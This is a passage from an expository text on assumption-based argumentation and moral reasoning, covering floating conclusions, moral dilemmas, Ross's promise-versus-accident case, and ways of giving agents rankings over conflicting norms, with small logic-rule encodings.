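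In Horty's own example, a man's parents are both dying, and each has half a million dollars. The man wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least half a million within six weeks. His brother, who is as reliable as anyone can be, writes that Father is leaving his money to the brother but Mother is leaving hers to the man. His equally reliable sister writes that Mother is leaving her money to the sister but Father is leaving his to the man. The letters contradict each other, but the man inherits half a million whichever letter is right. Horty thinks the man should not conclude that he will inherit, and says that most people who have heard the example share his suspicion. At least one letter is wrong, so both might be, and the man might get nothing.

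Horty then asks what would happen if only the brother had written. The man could reasonably rely on that letter. If the sister's letter ought to make him less confident, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument. In Horty's view, people accept floating conclusions because they assume that one of the extensions must be right, and a sceptic need not grant that.

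The same test gives the opposite result for the rescuer. Suppose she has seen only Ann in the water and then notices Ben. She may now be unsure whom to save, but she has no new reason to doubt that she should save someone. The brother's letter is evidence that the sister's is false, whereas Ben's danger is not evidence against Ann's claim to help.

The grounded semantics handles this case badly. If *ann_in_danger* is the only fact, there are no attacks, and both *save_ann* and *someone_rescued* follow from the grounded extension. If *ben_in_danger* is added, the grounded extension becomes empty. A robot that acted only on grounded conclusions would rescue Ann if only she were in danger, but would let both her and Ben drown if both were. The patient's robot also did nothing, but that at least followed one of its principles, whereas neither duty to rescue calls for doing nothing.

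### Putting the difference into the rules

The pattern of attacks does not distinguish the rescue from the yacht. If an encoder makes trust in the brother and trust in the sister the two assumptions, and lets each letter count against the other, the inheritance is a floating conclusion, as the rescue is. Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies to Horty that the encoder should express the difference in the rules. Horty also described two spies who report that the enemy has retreated but disagree about the route. Prakken agrees that the commander should not rely on them, and suggests as a general principle that a contradiction between two witnesses is a reason to trust neither. In ABA, adding the fact *reports_conflict* and two rules could make the contraries of both trust assumptions derivable. The only stable extension would then be the empty set,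 and the retreat would not follow.

Prakken keeps floating conclusions where no such principle applies. In his example, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name. Dutch and Norwegian people both tend to like ice skating, so Rykkje probably does too. His birthplace and name suggest different nationalities, but this conflict does not make either statistical generalisation less reliable.

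Horty had already worried about adjusting the input in this way. When someone proposed splitting each sibling's letter into two separate claims, which would also block the inheritance, he called this "wishful formalization", meaning that the encoder tailors the input to get the desired output. Prakken shares the worry and asks for general criteria. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, object that appealing to hidden principles doesn't explain why some examples seem to have them and others don't. They would accept a floating conclusion by default, unless the conflict discredits the sources, as with the spies, or there is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion doesn't follow. In one of Horty's examples, Carol works in College Park and her spouse works in Alexandria, so they may well compromise by living in Washington, which is close to both.

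The rescuer's conclusion meets both conditions, since the two duties do not discredit each other and dividing her time between Ann and Ben would probably save neither. However, Schuster and colleagues suspect that reasoning about action may differ from reasoning about belief, and they give a legal example. Police find stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he says he bought it. Stealing it and buying stolen goods are both crimes. German law allows a court to convict him of the lesser offence, since he must have committed one of them, while Dutch law requires evidence of which one. Logic can't settle which system is better, because they differ over what justifies punishment.

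### Duties that survive every stance

People who distrust floating conclusions can still secure a duty to rescue someone by stating that duty separately, as an example in Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer (2024), *Defeasible Normative Reasoning*, shows. The paper's logic blocks floating conclusions so that the remaining obligations are uncontroversial enough to act on. It finds the largest sets of norms that a person can apply together without breaking a constraint, then keeps only the norms that belong to all of these sets. The obligations that follow from those norms hold whichever consistent stance a person takes.

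In the example, Wilma has registered for two conferences, which gives her a reason to attend each, and then learns that they are on the same day and far apart. It no longer follows that she has a duty to attend the first or that she has a duty to attend the second. She still has a duty to attend one or the other, but only because she also promised her supervisor that she would go to at least one. She also ought to apply for funding for whichever conference she attends. If the logic permits reasoning by cases, a duty to apply follows from her promise. Otherwise, every argument for applying depends on one of the disputed norms, so the duty to apply, which is a floating conclusion, does not follow.

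The rescuer's encoding can include something like Wilma's promise as a third assumption, *duty_to_someone*, with the rule someone_rescued ← ann_in_danger, duty_to_someone. If no rule derives the contrary of this assumption, it belongs to both stable extensions and is the only assumption in the grounded extension. That someone is rescued is then no longer a floating conclusion. But neither *save_ann* nor *save_ben* follows from the grounded extension, so a cautious robot would have a duty to rescue someone but no act to perform. Its designers would also have to let it pick one person at random.

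### Two oughts or one

Credulous and sceptical acceptance correspond to two philosophical views of what a conflict of duties is. The view matching credulous acceptance goes back to Bas van Fraassen, who argued in 1973 that *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, should not rule out unresolvable conflicts. As *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* reconstructs his reasoning, it is a tenable ethical position that such conflicts exist, and a logic of obligation should not rest on a thesis that excludes tenable ethical positions. He argued against the thesis that what ought to be is, roughly, what would be best, and started instead from the commands in force. He proposed that something ought to be the case if it follows from satisfying some maximal set of commands that can all be satisfied together.

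Horty later showed how to express van Fraassen's proposal in default logic, which ABA can represent, and in 2003 he set out two readings of moral conflict. On the conflict reading, which is credulous acceptance, a person ought to do whatever follows from at least one extension, so the rescuer ought to save Ann and ought to save Ben. On the disjunctive reading, she ought to do only what follows from every extension, so she has a single duty to save Ann or Ben. This is sceptical acceptance of shared conclusions, including floating ones. Sceptical acceptance based on shared arguments gives neither result unless the encoder adds a separate duty, as in Wilma's case.

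Neither reading gives the rescuer a duty to save both people, even if an encoder adds the rule `both_saved ← save_ann, save_ben`. The rule requires both duties, but a set containing both attacks itself, so `both_saved` cannot be derived from any extension.

The credulous policy is peculiar when applied to beliefs, because someone who followed it would conclude both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not. Horty considers weakening each conclusion to "there is good reason to believe" it, but objects that this leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist. The weaker version is less of a problem for duties. The rescuer does have a good moral reason to save Ann and another to save Ben, even if knowing this won't help her choose between them.

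The conflict reading is incompatible with *agglomeration*, the principle that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. Bernard Williams rejected this principle in 1965 to allow for moral conflict. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of conflict but considers rejecting every use of the principle too crude. If the rescuer ought to save Ann and ought to radio for an ambulance, surely she ought to do both. ABA gives this result without a special provision, since rules can combine consequences only when they belong to the same extension.

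### Whether genuine dilemmas exist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two acts and can do either one but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The underlying principles can still be consistent. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people could obey all of them. The rescuer's duties meet that standard, because deleting *ben_in_danger* leaves one stable extension containing both, but this doesn't help the rescuer when two people are in danger.

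One of the two main arguments against the existence of moral dilemmas combines agglomeration with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the rescuer ought to save Ann and ought to save Ben, then by agglomeration she ought to save both. That implies she can save both, but she can't. The argument doesn't work against the conflict reading, under which agglomeration doesn't hold between rival extensions.

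The other argument, which is harder to answer, assumes that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and that if a person ought to do something, she also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Saving Ben involves leaving Ann, so if the rescuer ought to save Ben, she ought to leave Ann, whom she also ought to save. The rule `leave_ann ← save_ben` can reproduce this in ABA. One extension then supports saving Ann and the other supports leaving her, so on the conflict reading saving her is both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas commonly deny that a duty to do something extends to everything it involves. In ABA, they could omit the rule or treat `leave_ann` as a description of what happens instead of a duty.

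The disjunctive reading keeps all four principles because it gives the rescuer no duty to save Ann or Ben in particular. Brink (1994) defends this view in *Moral conflict and its structure*. He accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but argues that the only obligation in them is to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting prima facie obligations. That seems right for two strangers in the water, since few people would say that the rescuer does wrong no matter whom she saves. Opponents of dilemmas say the same about Sophie, whose case has the same structure, but it is much harder to believe that she has met all her obligations.

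### What the rescuer owes Ben

Defenders of dilemmas often appeal to what the rescuer should feel afterwards. Williams argued that the ought she does not act on may persist and give rise to regret, and Marcus argued in 1980 that guilt can be appropriate even after the best available choice. As Nair (2015) summarizes the argument in *Moral dilemmas*, guilt is appropriate only if one ought to have done otherwise. In some hard choices, guilt is appropriate whatever one does, which suggests that these choices are genuine dilemmas.

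Plain ABA has no way to represent this remainder. Once the rescuer accepts {duty_to_ann}, *duty_to_ben* is outside her position and supports none of its conclusions. Those conclusions include *ben_yields*, but deriving it doesn't show that anything was lost. If Ben had shouted that he could swim ashore, an encoder might have added the rule ben_yields ← ben_declines_help, and *ben_yields* would follow even though the rescuer had nothing to regret.

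The encoder can add the debt with two further rules:

```
amends_to_ben ← save_ann, ben_in_danger
amends_to_ann ← save_ben, ann_in_danger
```

The rescuer owes something to Ben if she saves Ann, such as an explanation to his family. If the encoder also derives *amends_due* from either a debt to Ben or a debt to Ann, it follows from both stable extensions, by a different argument in each. The claim that guilt is appropriate whatever the rescuer does is therefore a floating conclusion as well.

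These rules derive the debt from Ben's danger and Ann's rescue, without using the duty to Ben. A rule such as `amends_to_ben ← save_ann, duty_to_ben` would never apply in an acceptable position, because saving Ann while Ben is in danger defeats `duty_to_ben`. This is awkward for Williams and Marcus, who think that the unmet obligation explains the remainder. It helps their opponents, who can say that regret and amends are appropriate even when nobody did wrong. For example, a careful driver who hits a child running into the road may feel terrible and want to help the family, though she has not failed in a duty.

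An encoder who sides with Williams could change what the assumptions represent. *ben_has_claim* would then follow from *ben_in_danger* alone, and the assumption would be that the rescuer acts on Ben's claim. Ann's case would be encoded the same way. The rescuer still has to give up one of the two assumptions, but both claims now hold in every extension, including the grounded one, and a debt to Ben can follow from his claim. Marcus could read these claims as full obligations, one of which the rescuer cannot avoid breaching. Brink could accept the same rules and extensions but read the claims as prima facie obligations.

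## A promise broken to help at an accident

A man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way he comes across a serious accident. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) thinks the man would certainly be justified in missing the appointment to help the victims. The rescuer who had to choose between Ann and Ben had no reason to prefer either, but here one duty clearly overrides the other, so a good encoding should give one answer.

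Ross uses the case against two simpler theories. As he reads Kant, duties such as keeping promises never give way to duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross replies that if he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would keep the promise. He thinks promises normally come before benevolence, except when the good benevolence would do is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial.

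### An exception and an exception to it

Let *p* be the assumption that the promise binds and *h* the assumption that the duty to help binds. Their contraries are *promise_yields* and *help_yields*.

```
promised       ←
accident       ←
meet           ← promised, p
stop           ← accident, h
promise_yields ← accident, h
help_yields    ← other_helper
```

Nobody else has stopped yet, so *other_helper* is not among the facts and the last rule does not apply. The fifth rule derives *promise_yields* from *h* and the accident, so *h* attacks *p*. Nothing attacks *h*, so {h} is the only stable extension and the traveller stops.

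The attack here is deliberately one-way, to represent Ross's judgment that the accident is serious and the meeting trivial. In the example of the patient who refused her medicine, a one-way attack could have resulted from someone forgetting a rule. A Kantian of the kind Ross describes would replace the fifth rule with help_yields ← promised, p, and the only stable extension would be {p}. ABA can represent either view equally well.

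If another driver is already treating the victims, we add the fact *other_helper*. Then *help_yields* follows from facts alone, so even the empty set attacks *h*.

| Set | Nobody else is helping | Another driver is helping |
|---|---|---|
| { } | admissible, not stable | admissible, not stable |
| {p} | not admissible | stable |
| {h} | stable | attacks itself |
| {p, h} | attacks itself | attacks itself |

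The traveller should now keep the appointment. Researchers use the term *reinstatement* for when an assumption becomes acceptable again because something else defeats its attacker. Nobody has to enter the promise again. This is consistent with Ross's view that when we break a promise to relieve distress, we "do not for a moment cease to recognize" the prima facie duty to keep it.

The chain can continue, with each new link reversing the verdict. For example, the other driver might faint at the sight of blood. To allow for this, the encoder adds a third assumption, *c*, that the other driver can cope, and changes the last rule to help_yields ← other_helper, c. If the driver faints and a further rule derives the contrary of *c*, then *h* is acceptable again, *p* is not, and the traveller should stop.

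The encoding can be criticised for dropping the duty to help altogether, since a second helper would still do the victims some good. Ross can answer that the good the traveller could add is probably no longer very great, so the promise comes first. But that depends on the accident. With five victims and only one other helper, *help_yields* should not follow, and the encoder would have to write that exception into the rule.

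### Why the tests agree

In both versions, the grounded, complete, preferred, ideal and stable tests all select the same set. This always happens in a finite flat framework whose attacks form no cycle. To see why, one can draw an arrow from one assumption to another whenever an argument for the second one's contrary uses the first. In the accident case, the only arrow runs from *h* to *p*. If the arrows form no cycle, one can list the assumptions so that every arrow points down the list. One then goes down the list, accepting an assumption if every argument for its contrary uses an assumption already rejected, and rejecting it otherwise.

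The accepted assumptions form a stable set, because each rejected assumption has an argument against it that rests only on accepted ones (or on facts alone), and no accepted assumption does. They also form the grounded extension, because the procedure accepts an assumption only after defeating all its attackers. Every complete extension contains the grounded one, and adding any assumption to a stable set creates a conflict, so there is only one complete extension. In a flat framework, stable, preferred and ideal sets are all complete, so they are all this same set.

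So when every test returns the same verdict, that is a fact about the pattern of attacks and gives the verdict no extra moral support. The Kantian's encoding has no cycle either, and every test tells the traveller to drive on. (Cycles can make the tests disagree, as a ring of three duties will show.)

### The exchange as a tree

Čyras and colleagues describe *dispute trees*, which present this reasoning as an exchange between a proponent and an opponent. The root is the proponent's argument for the disputed conclusion. Each of the proponent's arguments is followed by all the arguments that attack it, and each of the opponent's arguments is followed by exactly one reply that attacks it.

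Suppose the proponent argues that the traveller should keep the appointment because the promise binds ({p} ⊢ meet). The opponent's only attack is that there has been an accident and the duty to help binds, so the promise yields ({h} ⊢ promise_yields). The proponent replies that another driver is already helping, so the duty to help yields ({ } ⊢ help_yields). That reply rests on facts alone, so nothing can attack it, and the tree ends after three arguments. If there is no other driver, the proponent has no reply, and there is no dispute tree for keeping the appointment.

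A finite dispute tree shows that its conclusion follows from the grounded extension. The tree for the physician choosing between her son and her patient is infinite, because the opponent always answers the promise with the patient's need and the proponent always answers the need with the promise. The tree is still *admissible*, because no argument appears on both sides. It shows that going to the library is a defensible position, but the opponent could draw a similar tree for staying.

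Trees like these can explain a program's output to someone who would otherwise see only its conclusions. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (Schulz and Toni, 2014) gives the example of an eye doctor, Dr Smith, and his shortsighted patient Peter, a student who likes sport and is afraid to touch his own eyes. Dr Smith favours laser surgery, but his decision-support program recommends an intraocular lens. The program outputs an *answer set*, which is a solution to a logic program and corresponds to a stable extension of a matching ABA framework. It includes the lens and omits the surgery, but gives no reason for either.

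Schulz and Toni's *attack trees* show the reason. The argument for surgery assumes that Peter is not short of money. Another argument attacks it by concluding that he is short of money, because he is a student and nothing shows that his parents are rich. Dr Smith may be surprised that the explanation involves money, and he can ask Peter whether his parents are rich. If they are, the program's rules give two answer sets, one with surgery and one with a corrective lens.

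The explanation is also fairly short, because each attack tree corresponds to an admissible fragment of the stable extension and leaves out conclusions irrelevant to the one being explained. However, it justifies a verdict only relative to the rules. For example, the tree includes the rule that a serious accident overrides a promise, but no argument for that rule.

### Exceptions and priorities as ordinary rules

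The accident encoding uses a general technique from an article on legal reasoning, *Abstract Argumentation* (Kowalski and Toni, 1996). *Abstract Argumentation* rewrites a rule that has exceptions, "P if Q", as "P if Q and S cannot be shown". In ABA, "S cannot be shown" is an assumption and S is its contrary. The rewritten rule has no exceptions, so people who disagree about a case now disagree about whether S can be shown.

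The same technique can express priorities. In one of their examples, European law permits the sale of a product in Italy, but Italian law forbids it because the product is called "pasta" and does not contain durum wheat. To give European law priority, the encoder adds to the Italian rule the condition that nobody can show that the product may be sold, and adds no matching condition to the European rule.

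That shortcut fails when a rule outranks one rival but not another. Kowalski and Toni give three rules about thieves. Thieves should be punished (r1), thieves who are minors should not be punished (r2), and violent thieves should be punished (r3). Here r3 outranks r2, and r2 outranks r1. The solution is to name the rules and give each an assumption that it is undefeated. With *u1*, *u2* and *u3* as those assumptions, and *r1_defeated*, *r2_defeated* and *r3_defeated* as their contraries, the encoding is:

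```
punish      ← thief, u1
spare       ← thief, minor, u2
r1_defeated ← thief, minor, u2
punish      ← thief, violent, u3
r2_defeated ← thief, violent, u3
```

If John is a thief and a minor, *u2* attacks *u1*. The only stable extension is then {u2, u3}, so he should not be punished. If he is also violent, *u3* attacks *u2*, which reinstates *u1*. The stable extension is then {u1, u3}, and it follows from r1 as well as r3 that he should be punished.

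Priorities can also be the conclusions of arguments. In another of their examples, the owner of a villa wants to alter its exterior. One rule forbids altering protected buildings, and a later rule permits altering buildings that need restructuring. The principle that later rules prevail would allow the alteration. But another principle gives rules about artistic buildings priority over rules about town planning, which favours the prohibition. Kowalski and Toni resolve this conflict by applying the principle about later rules to the two principles themselves. The principle about artistic buildings is more recent, so it prevails, and the owner may not alter the villa.

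The villa's encoding contains a cycle, because the permission and the prohibition are each used in an attack on the other. It still has a grounded extension that is also stable, because the argument about priorities resolves the conflict between them. The tests always agree when an encoding has no cycles, but they can also agree when it has one.

The traveller's encoder could do something similar by having the promise and the duty to help attack each other at first, with *help_first* as a condition on one attack and *promise_first* on the other. A rule could then derive *help_first* from a serious injury and the assumption that the meeting is trivial. If the friend turns out to be waiting for a lift to hospital, that assumption fails and the rule no longer supports *help_first*. In a 2008 version by Toni, which Čyras and colleagues summarise, sentences such as "r < r′" belong to the language,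 so rules can derive them like any other conclusion.

This approach leaves the tests for extensions unchanged, and a critic can attack a priority like anything else that rests on an assumption. However, it requires more rules, some of which concern other rules and have no direct moral content. The alternative is to keep the rules simple and add a ranking from outside.

### How serious an accident?

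Ross's condition depends on how much good stopping would do and how important the promise is, but the fact *accident* captures neither. Someone encoding the case could write separate facts for minor, moderate and severe accidents, but would then need rules for every combination of severity and kind of promise.

*Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2026) extends ABA so that rules can contain variables and numerical conditions. In its tax example, anyone with an income must pay tax unless exempt. People are exempt if they earn at most 16,000 and have only a salary, and a foreign income of 10,000 or more counts as another source. Someone with a salary of 12,000 is therefore exempt, but must pay if they also receive 15,000 from abroad. The foreign income defeats the exemption and so reinstates the general duty to pay, which plays the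 same role here as the promise.

For the traveller, let H be the harm that stopping would prevent and I the importance of the promise, each scored from 0 to 10. The assumption *p(H, I)* is that the promise binds in a case with those scores, and *h(H, I)* is that the duty to help does. Three rules are enough for the conflict:

```
promise_yields(H, I) ← h(H, I), H ≥ 6, H ≥ 3I
help_yields(H, I)    ← p(H, I), H < 6
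help_yields(H, I)    ← p(H, I), H < 3I
```

Under the first rule, the traveller should break the promise only if the harm is great (at least 6) and the promise is comparatively trivial (the harm is at least three times its importance). The other two rules give the promise priority in all remaining cases, as Ross thinks it normally has. If the harm is 9 and the importance of the promise is 2, the traveller should stop. If the harm is 9 but the importance is 4, he should keep the promise, because 9 is less than three times 4. If the harm is 5, he should keep even a promise of importance 1.

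De Angelis and colleagues prove that replacing the variables with every possible value, called *grounding*, turns any constrained framework into an ordinary one. The familiar tests then apply to it. But there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 10, so grounding these three rules would produce infinitely many rules. They therefore also define arguments and attacks that keep the variables, and identify conditions under which the results match those from grounding. For instance, the single argument {H ≥ 6, H ≥ 3I, h(H, I)} ⊢ promise_yields(H, I) covers every case in which the promise gives way.

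Numerical conditions would also have prevented the mismatch in the patient's case, where a rule for *high* risk did not apply to a *very high* one, because a condition such as "risk ≥ 6" covers every higher score. But when the promise has an importance of 2, the traveller must now stop for a harm of 6 and drive on for a harm of 5.9. Nothing in Ross supports that cut-off or the factor of three. He thought a verdict on a particular case was never more than a "considered opinion", and he would probably have thought such precision absurd. Still, a critic can dispute a stated threshold more easily than the word "serious".

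### Exceptions that nobody listed

The friend may have cancelled the meeting, the accident may be a scene in a film, or the traveller may have made the promise under duress. Moral *particularists* argue that the list of such exceptions has no end. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, holds that a feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. A promise is normally a reason to act, but only under certain conditions, such as the absence of duress. On this view, no list of principles and exceptions completed in advance could capture what a person with good moral judgement knows.

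A promise that gives way to an accident still gave the traveller a reason to keep it, but a promise made at gunpoint may never have done so. The rule promise_yields ← duress would blur this distinction, because it derives the same contrary as in the accident case. A better encoding would derive a *binding* promise from *promised* and an assumption of free consent, and let duress defeat that assumption. But the encoder has to think of duress first. If no rule mentions it, ABA treats the coerced promise like any other, and without a cycle, keeping it will pass every test.

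ABA has a partial defence, because the encoder can handle a new exception to *p* by adding a rule without changing the old ones. In practice, an incomplete list of exceptions is therefore usable and easy to extend, but the particularist's point was that the list will always be incomplete.

Henry Richardson's 1990 article *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* offers a reply that does not depend on completeness. In his method of specification, which Beauchamp and Childress later adopted, people add clauses to a norm when a problem calls for it, saying for example when, how or by whom an act is to be done. They defend the narrower norm by how well it fits with their other commitments. The traveller might specify "keep your promises" as "keep your appointments unless someone needs urgent help that only you can give". A particularist could answer that judgment then decides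 the case and the norm merely records the result, but that record is still useful to a programmer or to another traveller facing a similar choice.

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) builds on Richardson's idea with a method for writing rules for robots. The people affected, along with lawyers, carers, engineers and others, first choose general principles, with Ross's list as a starting point. They connect these to what the robot can do and write preliminary rules. They then look for concerns each rule raises, resolve conflicts where they can, and add "unless" clauses, called *defeaters*. They put each revised rule through the same checks.

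Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, but the user may be undressed, so a defeater keeps the curtains closed to protect privacy. The refusal might upset the user, so a further defeater makes the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. ABA could represent this with the same pattern of attacks as the accident with a second helper, but the moral relation is different. The second helper removes most of the need for the traveller's help. Distress doesn't reduce the user's need for privacy, but someone has judged that the distress matters more.

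Townsend and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and they leave the dispute over particularism open. They do not think a complete rule would be desirable, since it would be too long to learn or use. They suggest stopping when further work no longer increases confidence in the rule. That is reasonable advice for engineers, although a group can become confident because nobody in it has thought of a case the rule gets wrong. As the rule stands, the robot will open the curtains for an undressed and distressed user even if there is a crowd outside the window, and the rule would need another defeater to make the robot offer a dressing gown first.

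## An agent that ranks its norms

Listing exceptions one at a time takes many rules, and people often find it easier to say that one norm matters more than another. Gaertner and Toni (2008), in *Preferences and Assumption-Based Argumentation for Conflict-Free Normative Agents*, gave a software agent such a ranking and used ABA to work out what the agent should do when its norms conflict.

The agent follows the BDI design, in which a program keeps separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. *Bridge rules* connect the stores. For example, one makes the agent intend an action if it believes the action will bring about something it desires. Norms are bridge rules too. In the paper's version of the commandment about coveting, an agent that believes the Bible is correct must not desire its neighbour's wife. Gaertner and Toni do not try to say what distinguishes norms from other bridge rules.

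### The dancer and Bob

Their main example is a man at a traditional ballroom who finds his friend Bob attractive. One norm is to desire a dance with anyone attractive, and another is not to intend a dance with anyone of one's own sex. A general bridge rule turns desires for actions into intentions. With shortened names, the rules are:

```
bob_attractive ←
bob_same_sex   ←
desire         ← bob_attractive
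intend         ← desire
not_intend     ← bob_same_sex
```

This first translation has no assumptions, so *intend* and *not_intend* both follow from facts, and no argument can attack either. Gaertner and Toni therefore add an assumption to each of the last two rules. The contrary of each assumption is the conclusion of the other rule, so the two assumptions attack each other. The dancer can now defend either intending to dance or not intending to, but neither conclusion follows from the grounded or the ideal extension. Gaertner and Toni describe this as avoiding the conflict without resolving it.

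The method needs no separate contrary rules, so it avoids the risk in the patient's case that the encoder leaves one out. However, it detects a conflict only when two conclusions are exact opposites. Dancing and going to the bar are incompatible, but neither is the negation of the other, so the encoder would still have to add that conflict by hand.

### Total, partial and conditional rankings

Resolving the conflict takes a ranking. In the simplest version, every norm, belief, desire and bridge rule has a number, and a lower number means greater importance. The program groups together the rules with the same or opposite conclusions and sorts each group by importance. A rule then applies only if no more important rule in its group does. Suppose the dancer ranks the norm about attraction first, the norm about partners of the same sex second, and the rule from desire to intention third. The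 last two form a group:

```
not_intend  ← bob_same_sex, u1
intend      ← desire, u2
r2_defeated ← bob_same_sex
```

As in the example of the thieves, *u1* and *u2* are assumptions that the rules are undefeated. The contrary of *u2* is *r2_defeated*, and no rule derives the contrary of *u1*. The only stable extension is {u1}, so the dancer does not intend to dance with Bob.

The norm about attraction ranks highest but makes no difference, because it only produced the desire. Gaertner and Toni compare just the last rule in each argument, which is called the *last-link principle*. An alternative is the *weakest-link principle*, which compares the least important element of each argument. Both principles give the same answer here, but they can give different answers under another ranking. Suppose the dancer ranks the rule from desire to intention first, the norm about partners of the same sex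 second, and the norm about attraction third. Under the last-link principle he intends to dance, because the rule from desire to intention outranks the norm on the other side. Under the weakest-link principle he does not (leaving his beliefs aside), because his argument for dancing also depends on the norm about attraction, which ranks lowest.

A total ranking also forces the agent to compare norms that never conflict. In a second version, the encoder compares only pairs of rules with opposite conclusions. Conflicting rules that nobody has ranked attack each other as before.

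In this version, a defeated rule still blocks the rules ranked below it. For John, the violent young thief, Kowalski and Toni's encoding reinstated the general rule that thieves should be punished. In Gaertner and Toni's translation, that general rule would stay defeated. John would still be punished, but only under the rule about violence.

In the third version, comparisons can have conditions, so priorities become conclusions of rules, as they did for the owner of the villa. One norm might outrank another when it is sunny but rank below it when it rains. A dancer ranks a dance above a drink if he considers himself a gentleman, but he may stop seeing himself that way after a few trips to the bar. Gaertner and Toni prove that the more flexible versions agree with the simpler ones on any ranking that both can express.

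The paper calls an agent's preferences its "normative personality". For example, a man who wants to dance with Bob will do so if he ranks his desires above the etiquette norm against men dancing together. Many people would say that this norm should not count at all, but a ranking can only lower its priority. Even if ranked last, the norm would apply whenever no other rule opposed it.

### Ranking whole positions

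All three versions turn the ranking into rules and leave the tests for extensions unchanged. Wakaki (2017), in *Assumption‐Based Argumentation Equipped with Preferences and its Application to Decision Making*, objects that such translations can generate a huge number of rules. In her system, first published in 2014, the encoder ranks sentences. The program finds the ordinary extensions, then uses the ranking to compare them.

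Let E and E′ be two extensions. Let D contain the consequences that only E has, and D′ those that only E′ has. Then E′ is at least as good as E if D′ contains a sentence φ that ranks at least as high as some sentence in D, and nothing in D ranks above φ. The relation is also transitive, so any extension at least as good as E′ is then at least as good as E. The program keeps every extension for which no other extension is strictly better.

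Čyras and colleagues illustrate this with Mary, who is choosing between two insurance policies. One costs £70 and has no exceptions, and the other costs £50 but does not give full coverage. Each policy has its own stable extension. Mary ranks full coverage above a low price, so only the extension with the £70 policy remains.

This method can select only from the extensions that plain ABA provides. For the Kantian traveller, the accident encoding has only one stable extension, in which he stops, so ranking the promise higher makes no difference.

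### Reversing an attack

Čyras and Toni (2016), in *ABA+*, apply the ranking earlier, to the attacks themselves. The ranking is a transitive relation ≤ between assumptions. An assumption *a* ranks strictly below *b*, written a < b, if a ≤ b holds and b ≤ a does not. In ABA+, a set A of assumptions attacks a set B if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *Normal attack*: some subset of A derives the contrary of an assumption *b* in B, and no member of that subset ranks strictly below *b*.
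- *Reverse attack*: some subset of B derives the contrary of an assumption *a* in A, and at least one member of that subset ranks strictly below *a*.

In ABA+, an argument attacks its target as usual unless it relies on an assumption that ranks below the target. If it does, the target attacks the assumptions behind the argument instead. ABA+ defines extensions the same way as plain ABA but applies the definitions to these new attacks, so without a ranking the two give the same results. An argument from facts alone relies on no assumptions, so no ranking can reverse its attack.

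The Kantian traveller ranks the promise above the duty to help, so the attack is reversed. The only stable extension now contains just the promise, and he drives on. *Properties of ABA+ for Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2016) gives an abstract example with the same structure.

Most other systems with preferences delete an attack from a lower-ranked source instead of reversing it. Deletion would leave no attacks here, so the traveller would have to both keep his appointment and stop. Reversal prevents this, since a set is conflict-free in ABA+ exactly when it is conflict-free in plain ABA, as Čyras and Toni prove.

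Reversing attacks also changes what the encoder's rules mean. Without reversal, the rule that the promise yields to the duty to help expresses a moral judgment that the accident matters more. Once a ranking can reverse the attack, the rule expresses only that the two duties conflict, and the ranking expresses the moral judgment.

ABA+ and Wakaki's method can give different results even when plain ABA has several extensions. In one of Čyras and Toni's examples, with the letters changed, *z* attacks *w*, *w* attacks *x*, *x* attacks *y*, and *y* and *z* attack each other. The stable extensions are {w, y} and {x, z}. The ranking puts *z* below *w* and *y* below *x*. Wakaki's method keeps both extensions, since each contains an assumption that outranks a member of the other. ABA+ reverses the attack on *w*, which leaves *w* unattacked and {w, y} as the only stable extension. Čyras and Toni think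 this is arguably correct, because the only attack on *w* came from a lower-ranked assumption. Someone comparing the extensions as wholes could reply that {x, z} also contains a higher-ranked assumption, which ABA+ does not count in its favour.

### Honesty, loyalty and a presumption

Nora works in a shop and thinks she saw her friend Tom take money from the till. The manager asks her about it. Let *h* be the assumption that honesty binds her, *l* that loyalty to Tom does, and *c* that Tom did take the money. There are two rules:

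```
tell    ← h, c
conceal ← l, c
```

The contrary of *h* is *conceal*, and the contrary of *l* is *tell*. The contrary of *c* is *mistaken*, which no rule derives. Nora ranks loyalty below both honesty and her presumption about Tom, so l < h and l < c.

| Assumptions used | Conclusion | Target | Used assumptions ranking below the target | Plain ABA | ABA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, c | tell | l | none | {h, c} attacks {l} | {h, c} attacks {l} |
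| l, c | conceal | h | l | {l, c} attacks {h} | {h} attacks {l, c} |

In plain ABA, the stable extensions are {h, c} and {l, c}. Every stable extension must contain *c* because nothing attacks it. The set of all three assumptions is not stable because it attacks itself. The grounded extension is {c}, so if Nora reasons cautiously, she believes that Tom took the money but reaches no conclusion about what to say.

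In ABA+, *l* and *c* can no longer attack *h*. Instead, *h* attacks the two together. {h, c} still attacks *l*, and nothing attacks {h, c}, so {h, c} is the only stable extension and also the grounded one. Nora should therefore tell the manager.

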